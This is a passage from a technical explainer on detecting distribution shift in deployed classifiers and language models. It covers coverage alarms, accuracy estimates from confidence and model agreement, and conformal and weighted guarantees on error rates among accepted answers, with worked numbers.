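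Saeed and colleagues ran similar monitors on their language models, using streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 shifted ones. Two of the monitors keep a running total of deviations from the usual values and raise an alarm when it gets too large. A third counts how often the model picks each option in a window of 50 cases and compares the counts with the usual frequencies. Each cell gives detection rates for the smaller and the larger model.

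| Monitor | New subject | New classes | Changed class frequencies | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 98% / 97% | 98% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 8% | 2% / 5% |
| Distance from source data | 97% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
| Chosen options | 97% / 94% | 94% / 98% | 95% / 99% | 70% / 64% | 6% / 10% |

When only the class frequencies change, each input still looks ordinary and gets the usual confidence, so the shift is visible only in the counts. This kind of shift did little harm to accuracy in these tests, but it was serious in the earlier epidemic example. Three of the six false-alarm rates in the table exceed the 5% that Saeed and colleagues aimed for.

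A system that writes free text has no fixed options to count, so its operators would need a test on hidden states or other features. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes counting how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. If nothing has changed, the expected share with 100 reference points and 50 new ones is 99/149, or 66%. A higher share suggests a shift. The paper's language tests covered detection of invented or machine-written text, so they don't show how well the method would monitor traffic.

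Such tests would probably raise alarms constantly in a public chatbot. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured shift in real prompts with MAUVE, a similarity score between 0 and 1. Random samples scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different groups of users about 0.61, and those from different places about 0.05.

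The size of the shift was a poor predictor of the harm. The researchers compared models trained on prompts unlike those in the test with models trained on prompts similar to them. When the shift was between periods, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When it was between user groups, the measured shift was slightly smaller, but the mismatched model lost 87% and won 2%. This may be partly because the two models shared much of their training data in the comparisons across periods.

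### A coverage monitor with windows of 500 cases

Coverage is the cheapest thing to monitor. If a system normally accepts 70% of cases, the standard error of coverage in a window of 500 is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.02
$$

or about two percentage points. In the earlier example of mixed traffic, a shift lowered coverage to 65% and raised the error rate among accepted answers from 5% to 16.5%. That fall is about 2.4 standard errors. If the operator sets the alarm there, about half of the windows will miss the shift, because observed coverage varies around 65%. In the other case, coverage fell to 40%, almost 15 standard errors, while the error rate was practically unchanged at 4.8%. The louder alarm therefore accompanied the shift that hadn't made accepted answers any worse.

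Larger windows detect smaller changes but take longer to fill. When unfamiliar cases made up a tenth of the traffic, coverage fell by only one percentage point, and the error rate rose to 7.2%. A window needs about 12,000 cases for a one-point fall to equal 2.4 standard errors. The alarm should also respond to increases in coverage, since the image cascades described earlier accepted more cases as the pictures degraded.

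Frequent checks cause false alarms too. About 1.6% of ordinary windows fall more than 2.4 standard errors from the expected value in either direction, so a system that uses this limit and fills 20 windows a day raises a false alarm roughly every three days. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between false alarms and delay, and sequential methods can control the error over a whole run. False alarms may be more frequent in practice, because one customer can send hundreds of similar cases, which makes coverage vary more than the formula assumes.

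### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, turns confidence scores into an estimate of accuracy:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out source cases.
2. Find the score $t$ that the same share of those cases exceeds.
3. Count the share of new, unlabelled inputs with scores above $t$. This is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose the model is right on 800 of 1,000 source cases, and 800 of the 1,000 score above 0.62. If 650 of 1,000 new inputs score above 0.62, the model's estimated accuracy on them is 65%. The estimate is correct only if the number of inputs scoring above 0.62 still equals the number the model gets right after the shift, though they don't have to be the same inputs.

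This often works well. On new versions of ImageNet, the estimate missed the true accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for an estimate from average confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the errors were 3.9 and 11.9 points, respectively. The method did much worse when the target images showed unfamiliar subgroups of known classes. Its error was 11.4 points for new subgroups and 4.2 for familiar ones on a set of animal images, and 18.3 and 10.3 on a set of object images.

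A misleading cue can make the estimate useless. The earlier X-ray model, which relied on chest drains, was right on 95% of cases at the first hospital. Its confidence had two levels, with 71% of cases at the higher one. To match the 95% accuracy, the method has to count as correct all of the higher-confidence cases and a random 83% of the rest. At the second hospital, half of the cases are at the higher level, so the same rule gives an estimated accuracy of 91%, while the true accuracy is 50%.

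Garg and colleagues prove that their method gives the right answer in a simplified problem with a misleading cue, however unreliable the cue becomes. But in that problem the other feature completely determines the label, which the faint shadow on the X-ray does not do. In their experiments, they also estimated accuracy on all inputs, whereas an operator needs the error rate among accepted answers. The operator could run the three steps on accepted cases only, but that would need its own test.

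### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When models agree with each other less often on new inputs, they have probably become less accurate. The simplest method trains two copies of a model with different random choices and uses the rate at which they disagree as the estimated error rate. When Garg and colleagues tested this method, its estimates were off by 6.6 percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-10 and by 17.9 on product reviews.

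*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a regularity across several models instead. On many datasets, a straight line relates the models' accuracy on source data to their accuracy on new data. Agreement between pairs of models then follows almost the same line:

$$
\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}) + b, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{source}}) + b
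$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, which brings the relation closer to a straight line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can fit $a$ and $b$ on agreement and then apply them to accuracy. The following made-up example uses three models and shows the converted values in brackets.

| Pair | Agreement on source data | Agreement on new data |
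|---|---|---|
| A and B | 84.1% (1.0) | 69.1% (0.5) |
| A and C | 88.5% (1.2) | 75.8% (0.7) |
| B and C | 93.3% (1.5) | 84.1% (1.0) |

The line has $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$. If model A is right on 90% of source cases, which is 1.28 on the probit scale, its estimated probit value on new data is $1.28 - 0.5 = 0.78$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 78%.

Developers can partly check the method by seeing whether the agreement points form a line. If they don't, developers shouldn't trust its estimates. On tumour slides from a new hospital, neither accuracy nor agreement formed a line. A less visible failure occurs when the models are too alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) made several versions of one pretrained model by lightly training it in different ways. Versions that differed only in the order or selection of training examples continued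 to agree on new data while their accuracy fell, so the estimates were too high. Compared with reordering the data, starting each version with a different random final layer reduced the average relative error from 37% to 15% on corrupted CIFAR-10, and from 10% to 6% on questions about Amazon reviews.

Agreement between different language models can also mislead. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the reasons for students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with human experts was 0.52 to 0.60. By contrast, in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which tested four models on eye charts in two modes each, agreement with the consensus predicted accuracy almost perfectly. For example, one combination of model and mode matched the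 consensus 44.2% of the time and was right 43.0% of the time. The method worked because the most common answer was right on most charts, which an operator can't check without labels.

Agreement among one model's repeated answers has the same weakness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that agreement among 50 samples only weakly predicted correctness. On difficult science questions, the most consistent frontier model reached high agreement in 77% of cases and was wrong in 48% of those.

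### Why unlabelled data can't settle it

The earlier symptom example, in which an epidemic and a rise in referrals produced identical inputs and scores, shows the limit of all these estimates. The model predicts "healthy" for everyone, so its accuracy is 50% in the epidemic and 77% after the rise in referrals. Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy at 74% in both cases, which is nearly right for the referrals but far too high for the epidemic.

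Garg and colleagues proved that any such estimate needs an assumption about the shift, so more unlabelled data or a better formula wouldn't help. With text, the cause of the shift may not be in the input. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies shifts in variables that a model can't recover from the text, which might include where the user lives.

### What to do after an alarm

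The quickest response to an alarm is to defer more. Saeed and colleagues compared a system that switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm with one that kept its threshold. On exam questions, the smaller model's coverage was 9% with the switch and 18% without it, and its error rate among accepted answers was 10% instead of 27%. The difference was much smaller for the larger model, whose error rate was 12.5% instead of 16%. On news articles with changed class frequencies, the smaller model's coverage was 11 points lower with the switch, while its error rate was 6.5% instead of 7.1%. In one test with new classes, coverage was 5% instead of 14%, and the error rate was slightly higher. The two systems also used different risk scores, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

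Checking answers takes more work but measures the error rate directly. Suppose reviewers check 100 randomly chosen accepted answers and treat ten or more errors as a sign of trouble. They would find that many about 3% of the time if the true error rate is still 5%, and about 97% of the time if it has risen to 16.5%. At five minutes per answer, the check takes a little over eight hours. Many operators could spare that time at regular intervals rather than wait for an alarm, which some harmful shifts never set off.

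Refitting needs even more labels. When Saeed and colleagues trained the smaller model on a new task, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, 75 labelled examples didn't produce a reliable improvement. With 150, accuracy rose from 18% to 40%, and with 300 it reached 47%. Choosing a new threshold then requires more labelled cases, separate from the training examples. In a longer experiment, the retrained model reached 56% on the bank questions, but using 160 cases set aside for the threshold, the researchers found no threshold that met their 10% error target, so the system still deferred every bank question.

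## What error rate can be guaranteed under shift?

Developers can guarantee an error rate under shift if they know how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed, or if they can check answers from the new conditions. Otherwise, they can assume a limit on how much the mix of inputs changes, but the resulting guarantee is often too loose to be useful. The standard guarantees, called conformal guarantees, assume no shift.

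### A threshold with a proof attached

Conformal calibration uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that provably limits errors, however poor the model and its confidence score. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies a simple version to mathematics problems. Suppose a developer has $n$ labelled cases and wants users to receive wrong answers on at most a share $\alpha$ of all traffic.

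1. Compute $j = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, which is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down.
2. List the model's wrong answers to the labelled cases, from most to least confident.
3. Accept a new answer only if its confidence is higher than that of the $j$-th wrong answer on the list.

With 199 labelled cases and $\alpha = 5\%$, $j$ is 10. The threshold is the score of the tenth most confident wrong answer, so it would have let through nine wrong answers, or 4.5% of the labelled cases.

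The proof assumes that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 200 cases is equally likely. The system accepts a wrong answer to the new case only if that answer is among the ten most confident wrong answers of all 200. At most ten cases fit that description, and the new case is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance of accepting a wrong answer to it is at most 10/200, or 5%. This last step fails under shift because, if the new traffic contains more hard questions than the labelled data, the new case is more likely than a labelled case to be one of the ten.

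Even without shift, this doesn't limit selective risk to 5%, because the guarantee concerns wrong answers as a share of all traffic. If the system accepts half of the cases, 10% of the accepted answers can be wrong. In one of Chen and Li's tests, on problems like those used in training, the system aimed for a share of 6.5%. It accepted 41.0% of the problems, and wrong answers made up 7.1% of all problems, so its selective risk was 17%. (The guarantee is an average over possible calibration and test cases, so a single test can end up slightly above the target.)

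### Sets of answers in a cascade

Many conformal methods produce a set of possible answers instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. In that literature, "coverage" refers to whether the set contains the right answer, not to the share of cases a system answers itself.

Dou and colleagues use such sets to decide when a cascade should defer. Each model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times, and an option's score is the share of samples that did not choose it. The developer sets a threshold so that the right option scores at or below it on a share $1-\alpha$ of labelled questions, with a small correction for sample size. For a new question, the set contains every option that scores at or below the threshold. If the questions are exchangeable, the set contains the right option with probability at least $1-\alpha$, by the same kind of ranking argument as before.

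The cascade accepts an answer if the set has exactly one option, and otherwise calls the next model. Suppose the small model chooses A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. A's score is 0.375 and B's is 0.75. With a cutoff of 0.5, the set contains only A, so the cascade accepts A. With a cutoff of 0.8, the set contains A and B, so the cascade defers.

Each model's set misses the right option with probability at most $\alpha$, so the set's only option is wrong at most that often. In a cascade of $K$ models, wrong answers accepted from single-option sets therefore make up at most $K\alpha$ of the traffic. The guarantee doesn't cover answers that the cascade returns when the last model's set still has several options.

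Dou and colleagues tested two-model cascades from four model families on 18 benchmarks. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the Llama cascade's final sets missed the right answer on at most 13.0% of questions in each of eight benchmarks, well within the 20% limit. The small model handled 95.6% of questions alone on an easy reading benchmark, but none on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions.

Acceptance can fall to zero because an option that the model never chooses in 16 attempts gets the highest possible score, 1. If the right option has that score on more than 10% of the labelled questions, the cutoff rises to 1 and every set contains every option. This presumably happened on MMLU-Pro, where the small model's median set contained all ten options. The sets then satisfy the guarantee but don't help decide when to defer, and the cascade uses more compute than the large model alone.

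With the best settings for each method, the conformal cascade was more accurate than the best ordinary cascade in 49 of 72 combinations of model family and benchmark, tied in 6 and less accurate in 17. But the researchers chose both sets of settings using the test questions, so a developer shouldn't expect the same advantage. The calibration and test questions also came from the same benchmark each time, and Dou and colleagues say the cascade would need recalibration under covariate shift.

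### If no kind of input becomes more than B times as common

A simple bound applies when a shift changes only how common different kinds of input are. Let $p_g$ be the share of kind $g$ in the source traffic and $q_g$ its share in the target traffic. Let $a_g$ be the chance that the system accepts a wrong answer to an input of that kind, and suppose this chance stays the same. If no kind becomes more than $B$ times as common, then $q_g \le B p_g$ for every kind, and

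$$
\text{accepted errors in target} = \sum_g q_g a_g \;\le\; B \sum_g p_g a_g = B \times \text{accepted errors in source}
$$

A system with 70% coverage and 5% selective risk accepts wrong answers in 3.5% of its traffic. With $B = 3$, that share can rise to at most 10.5%. The system can measure its new coverage without labels, and dividing 10.5% by that coverage gives an upper limit on selective risk. The limit is 17.5% if coverage is now 60%, and 35% if coverage has fallen to 30%.

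Developers can combine this with conformal calibration by dividing the target error share by $B$. To keep accepted errors below 5% of traffic with $B = 3$, they calibrate for 1.67%. With 199 labelled cases, the stricter target moves the confidence threshold from the tenth most confident wrong answer to the third, so the system defers more cases even before any shift.

The bound can't be made tighter without further assumptions, because all the errors may be in the group whose share of cases grows most. This happens in the earlier epidemic example if we group patients by whether they are sick. Sick patients become five times as common. One in five of them has no symptom, so the system wrongly clears 20% of the sick both before and during the epidemic. Accepted errors therefore rise exactly fivefold, from 2% to 10% of all patients.

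The bound is guaranteed only if each kind of input keeps its own error rate. In the earlier X-ray example, no combination of chest drain and shadow becomes more than 1.7 times as common at the second hospital, so the bound would put errors at no more than 8.5% of cases, up from 5%. They actually reach 50%, because the drain is no longer a sign of the disease. Also, $B$ is infinite if the new traffic includes any kind of input absent from the source data.

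### Weighting the labelled cases

With a single number $B$, developers have to prepare for the worst kind of input becoming more common. If they know how common each input has become, they can calibrate for the actual change. Weighted conformal methods do this with the importance weights introduced earlier, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. The weighted version of Chen and Li's rule chooses a threshold for which

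$$
\frac{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i\ \text{accepted and wrong}} w_i}{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i} w_i} \le \alpha
$$

Here $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the new case, which the rule treats as an error to be safe. If all the weights are 1, this is the original rule, and with 199 labelled cases and nine accepted errors, the left side is 10/200.

The rule becomes very strict for kinds of input that are rare in the labelled data. In the earlier example of importance weighting, ten of 1,000 labelled cases resembled half of the new traffic, so each had a weight of 50. A new case of this kind raises the total weight from 1,000 to 1,050, so a 5% limit allows accepted errors with a combined weight of 52.5. The new case takes up 50 of that, leaving 2.5. The threshold therefore can't let through any errors on the ten similar cases, and can let through at most four on the other 990.

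The proof also requires the true weights, but developers normally have only estimates. If the estimated weight for some kind of input is half the true one, the rule counts errors on it at half their real frequency, and the guarantee no longer holds. Estimates are least reliable for kinds of input with few source examples, and these inputs often have the largest weights.

### Certifying risk and coverage together

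A system can meet almost any error limit by deferring nearly everything. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore study how to certify both that selective risk on the new traffic is at most $\alpha$ and that coverage is at least $\beta$. Their procedure looks for a threshold that satisfies both conditions and certifies none if it can't find one.

For the risk, it uses the fact that selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

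$$
\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\,w(x)\,A(x)\,(L - \alpha)\,\big] \le 0
$$

where $A(x)$ is 1 if the system accepts the case and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and equal weights, an accepted error adds 0.9 and an accepted right answer subtracts 0.1, so nine right answers balance one error. The procedure computes an upper confidence limit for this average from labelled source cases. It also computes a lower confidence limit for coverage from unlabelled target inputs.

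The amount of data needed depends on how demanding the coverage requirement is. Let $s$ be the gap between $\beta$ and the highest coverage possible at risk $\alpha$. Near that limit, the required numbers of labelled source cases $n$ and unlabelled target inputs $m$ grow roughly as

$$
n \propto \frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2}, \qquad m \propto \frac{\beta}{s^2}
$$

where $\kappa$ measures how far the error rate on borderline cases exceeds $\alpha$. Halving the gap therefore requires about four times as much data of each type.

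These rates assume known weights. Liu and colleagues prove that if a developer knows only that the weights are at most $B$, no amount of data is enough to certify a threshold reliably. They take $\alpha = \beta = 50\%$ and $B$ of at least 2. For any amount of data, they construct a case where a suitable threshold exists, with up to 25 percentage points of coverage to spare, but any procedure that rarely issues false certificates will issue no certificate at least half of the time.

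The construction uses many pairs of very narrow kinds of input. In one version, the model gets 75% of one kind wrong and 25% of the other. The shift makes one kind 50% more common and the other 50% less common. The pair's error rate becomes 62.5% if the harder kind becomes more common, and 37.5% if the easier kind does. A developer can learn which kind is harder from labelled source cases and which is becoming more common from target inputs, but needs both facts about the same pair. With enough pairs, the data almost never contain a labelled case and a target input from the same one, so the developer can't tell which of the two situations holds.

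The $B$-fold bound still holds here, but it can certify only systems whose errors were rare enough before the shift. Real inputs also have more structure than these pairs. The theorem shows that certification in general requires some assumption about the weights, but it does not show how often a reasonable assumption would work.

Liu and colleagues assume that developers can divide the inputs in advance into a fixed number of groups, so that every input in a group has the same weight. Their procedure estimates one weight per group and adds a safety margin for errors in the estimates. They tested it in 1,024 simulated settings, running each at least 1,000 times. The last column of the table shows the number of settings in which false certificates were significantly more frequent than the 5% allowed.

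| Method | Settings with certificates | Settings with too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights, with safety margin | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |

The first two methods issued no false certificates. The weighted conformal method failed in every setting where it issued certificates, but it isn't designed to guarantee selective risk and coverage together.

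The safety margin means the procedure needs a lot of data. In one setting, it needed 1,048,576 samples to certify reliably, compared with 16,384 when the weights were known, though the two procedures also differed in other ways. With about a million samples, it always certified with four groups, certified 72% of the time with eight, and never certified with 16 or more. Using fewer groups carries a different risk because the weights are more likely to vary within each group. When Liu and colleagues deliberately made the weights vary along with the errors inside the groups, the procedure issued false certificates, and its output gave no sign that they were false.

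Another test moved from Wikipedia questions (SQuAD) to news questions (NewsQA), with a maximum risk of 10% and a minimum coverage of 60%. The procedure issued no certificate in any of the 1,000 runs with Llama 3 8B or the 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labels on the news questions later showed that the highest possible coverage at 10% risk was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek, far below the required 60%. A method that treated its estimates as exact issued a certificate for Llama in 99.9% of runs, although the actual risk was about 28%.

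Refusing was therefore correct, but the procedure issued certificates in only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, so it might well have refused an achievable requirement too. The test is stronger evidence that unadjusted estimates shouldn't be trusted than that the procedure can identify achievable requirements.

### Guarantees that use feedback from a stream

If the system gets feedback on its answers as it runs, it can use the new data to set a threshold. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose a method for specialist language models whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or drug doses. The method aims to keep the selective risk near or below a limit at every point in the stream, a stronger requirement than limiting only the long-run average.

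For each of 15 candidate thresholds, the method keeps a running score $W$, which starts at 1. When an answer's confidence passes that threshold, the result of the check updates the score:

$$
W \leftarrow \begin{cases} W\,(1 + \lambda\alpha) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ W\,\big(1 - \lambda(1-\alpha)\big) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}
$$

The method chooses $\lambda$ before each check, based on earlier results. This works like a bet that the error rate is below $\alpha$. If the error rate is $\alpha$ or more, $W$ doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 150 is at most 1/150. The method certifies a threshold once its $W$ reaches 150, so the chance of certifying any unsafe threshold among the 15 is at most 10%. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold and defers everything until it has one.

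With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a right answer multiplies $W$ by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. A threshold's $W$ therefore takes 103 right answers in a row to reach 150, and each wrong answer adds about 12 to the number of right answers needed.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method ten times in each of 16 settings, 12 with medical exam questions and four with school mathematics. Most settings used difficult orderings, such as easy questions first and hard ones later, but three of the medical settings used random order. The method stayed within the error limit in all 160 runs, but in nine settings it deferred every question. A fixed threshold never deferred every question, but it exceeded the limit in at least one run in 14 settings.

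Shift may not be the main reason for the refusals. Eight of the medical settings had an error limit of 5% or 10%, while the model was wrong on 31.5% of the questions overall. The method also accepted nothing at those two limits in a separate test with the questions in random order, so the model was probably too weak to meet them in any order.

The tests also provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because each stream only rearranged questions from a single benchmark. In five other experiments, the researchers kept training the models during the stream. Four of these had error limits of 15% to 35%. Not counting the first 500 accepted answers of each run, the method stayed within the limit in all 80 runs and accepted at least 52% of the questions on average in each experiment. In the fifth, on mathematics problems with a 40% limit, the error rate among accepted answers ended at 32%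 on average but reached 58% at some point in at least one run.

Besides feedback, the guarantee requires that a stricter threshold never has a higher error rate, and that a threshold that is safe when the method certifies it stays safe. A sudden run of harder questions can make a certified threshold unsafe, and the basic version of the method never withdraws a certificate. Another version starts again at fixed intervals, which limits how long an outdated certificate can last, but each restart uses up roughly 100 to 400 cases.

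The method also needs a check on every answer, including those the system withholds, which is a large demand. Checking only accepted answers wouldn't show whether a more permissive threshold would be safe. If a check can finish before the answer goes out, the operator could simply withhold the answers that fail, so the method makes most sense when the results arrive later.

Checking only a random sample of answers reduces the work, but the method then needs more cases before it issues its first certificate. On mathematics problems with a 40% error limit, it needed about 70 cases when it checked every answer and about 705 when it checked a tenth of them. The number of runs that exceeded the limit at some point also rose, from 1 of 20 with full checking to 6 of 20 with sampling, although average error at the end remained well below the limit.

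### What labels from the new conditions buy

An operator who checks a random sample of accepted answers from the new traffic needs no weights and no assumption about the kind of shift. If the selective risk were 5% or more, the chance of finding no errors in 59 answers would be at most

$$
0.95^{59} \approx 0.048
$$

If an operator checks 59 accepted answers and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted answers is below 5%. Checking them takes about five hours at five minutes per answer. To show that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence, the operator needs 299 answers without an error.

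A good system can easily fail such a strict test. If the true risk is 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in 59 answers is only 30%. Larger samples leave room for some errors:

| Errors allowed in the sample | Answers to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 4 | 181 |

With 181 answers, a system whose true risk is 2% passes about 70% of the time. The operator has to choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps checking until the result looks good will pass unsafe systems too often. The operator must also fix the threshold before the check. The operator can try ten thresholds and keep whichever passes by testing each at 99.5% confidence, which takes 104 accepted answers without an error instead of 59. The result applies only to traffic like the sample, so the operator has to repeat the check after another shift.

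Labels from the new conditions also make conformal calibration valid again, because the labelled cases and new cases come from the same distribution. Chen and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one collection of mathematics problems and used it on a harder one, Omni-MATH. When the system accepted every completed answer, it answered 30.3% of all problems wrongly. A threshold calibrated on labelled Omni-MATH problems, with a target of 6.5%, reduced this share to 5.8%. When the model had twice as many tokens for each problem, calibrating the threshold reduced the share from 41.8% to 6.5%.

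The baseline in these comparisons has no threshold, so they don't show how much worse a threshold from the original collection would have done. The low share of errors also came mostly from deferral. In the first test, the reported results imply that the system answered only about 22% of the problems and got about 26% of those wrong.
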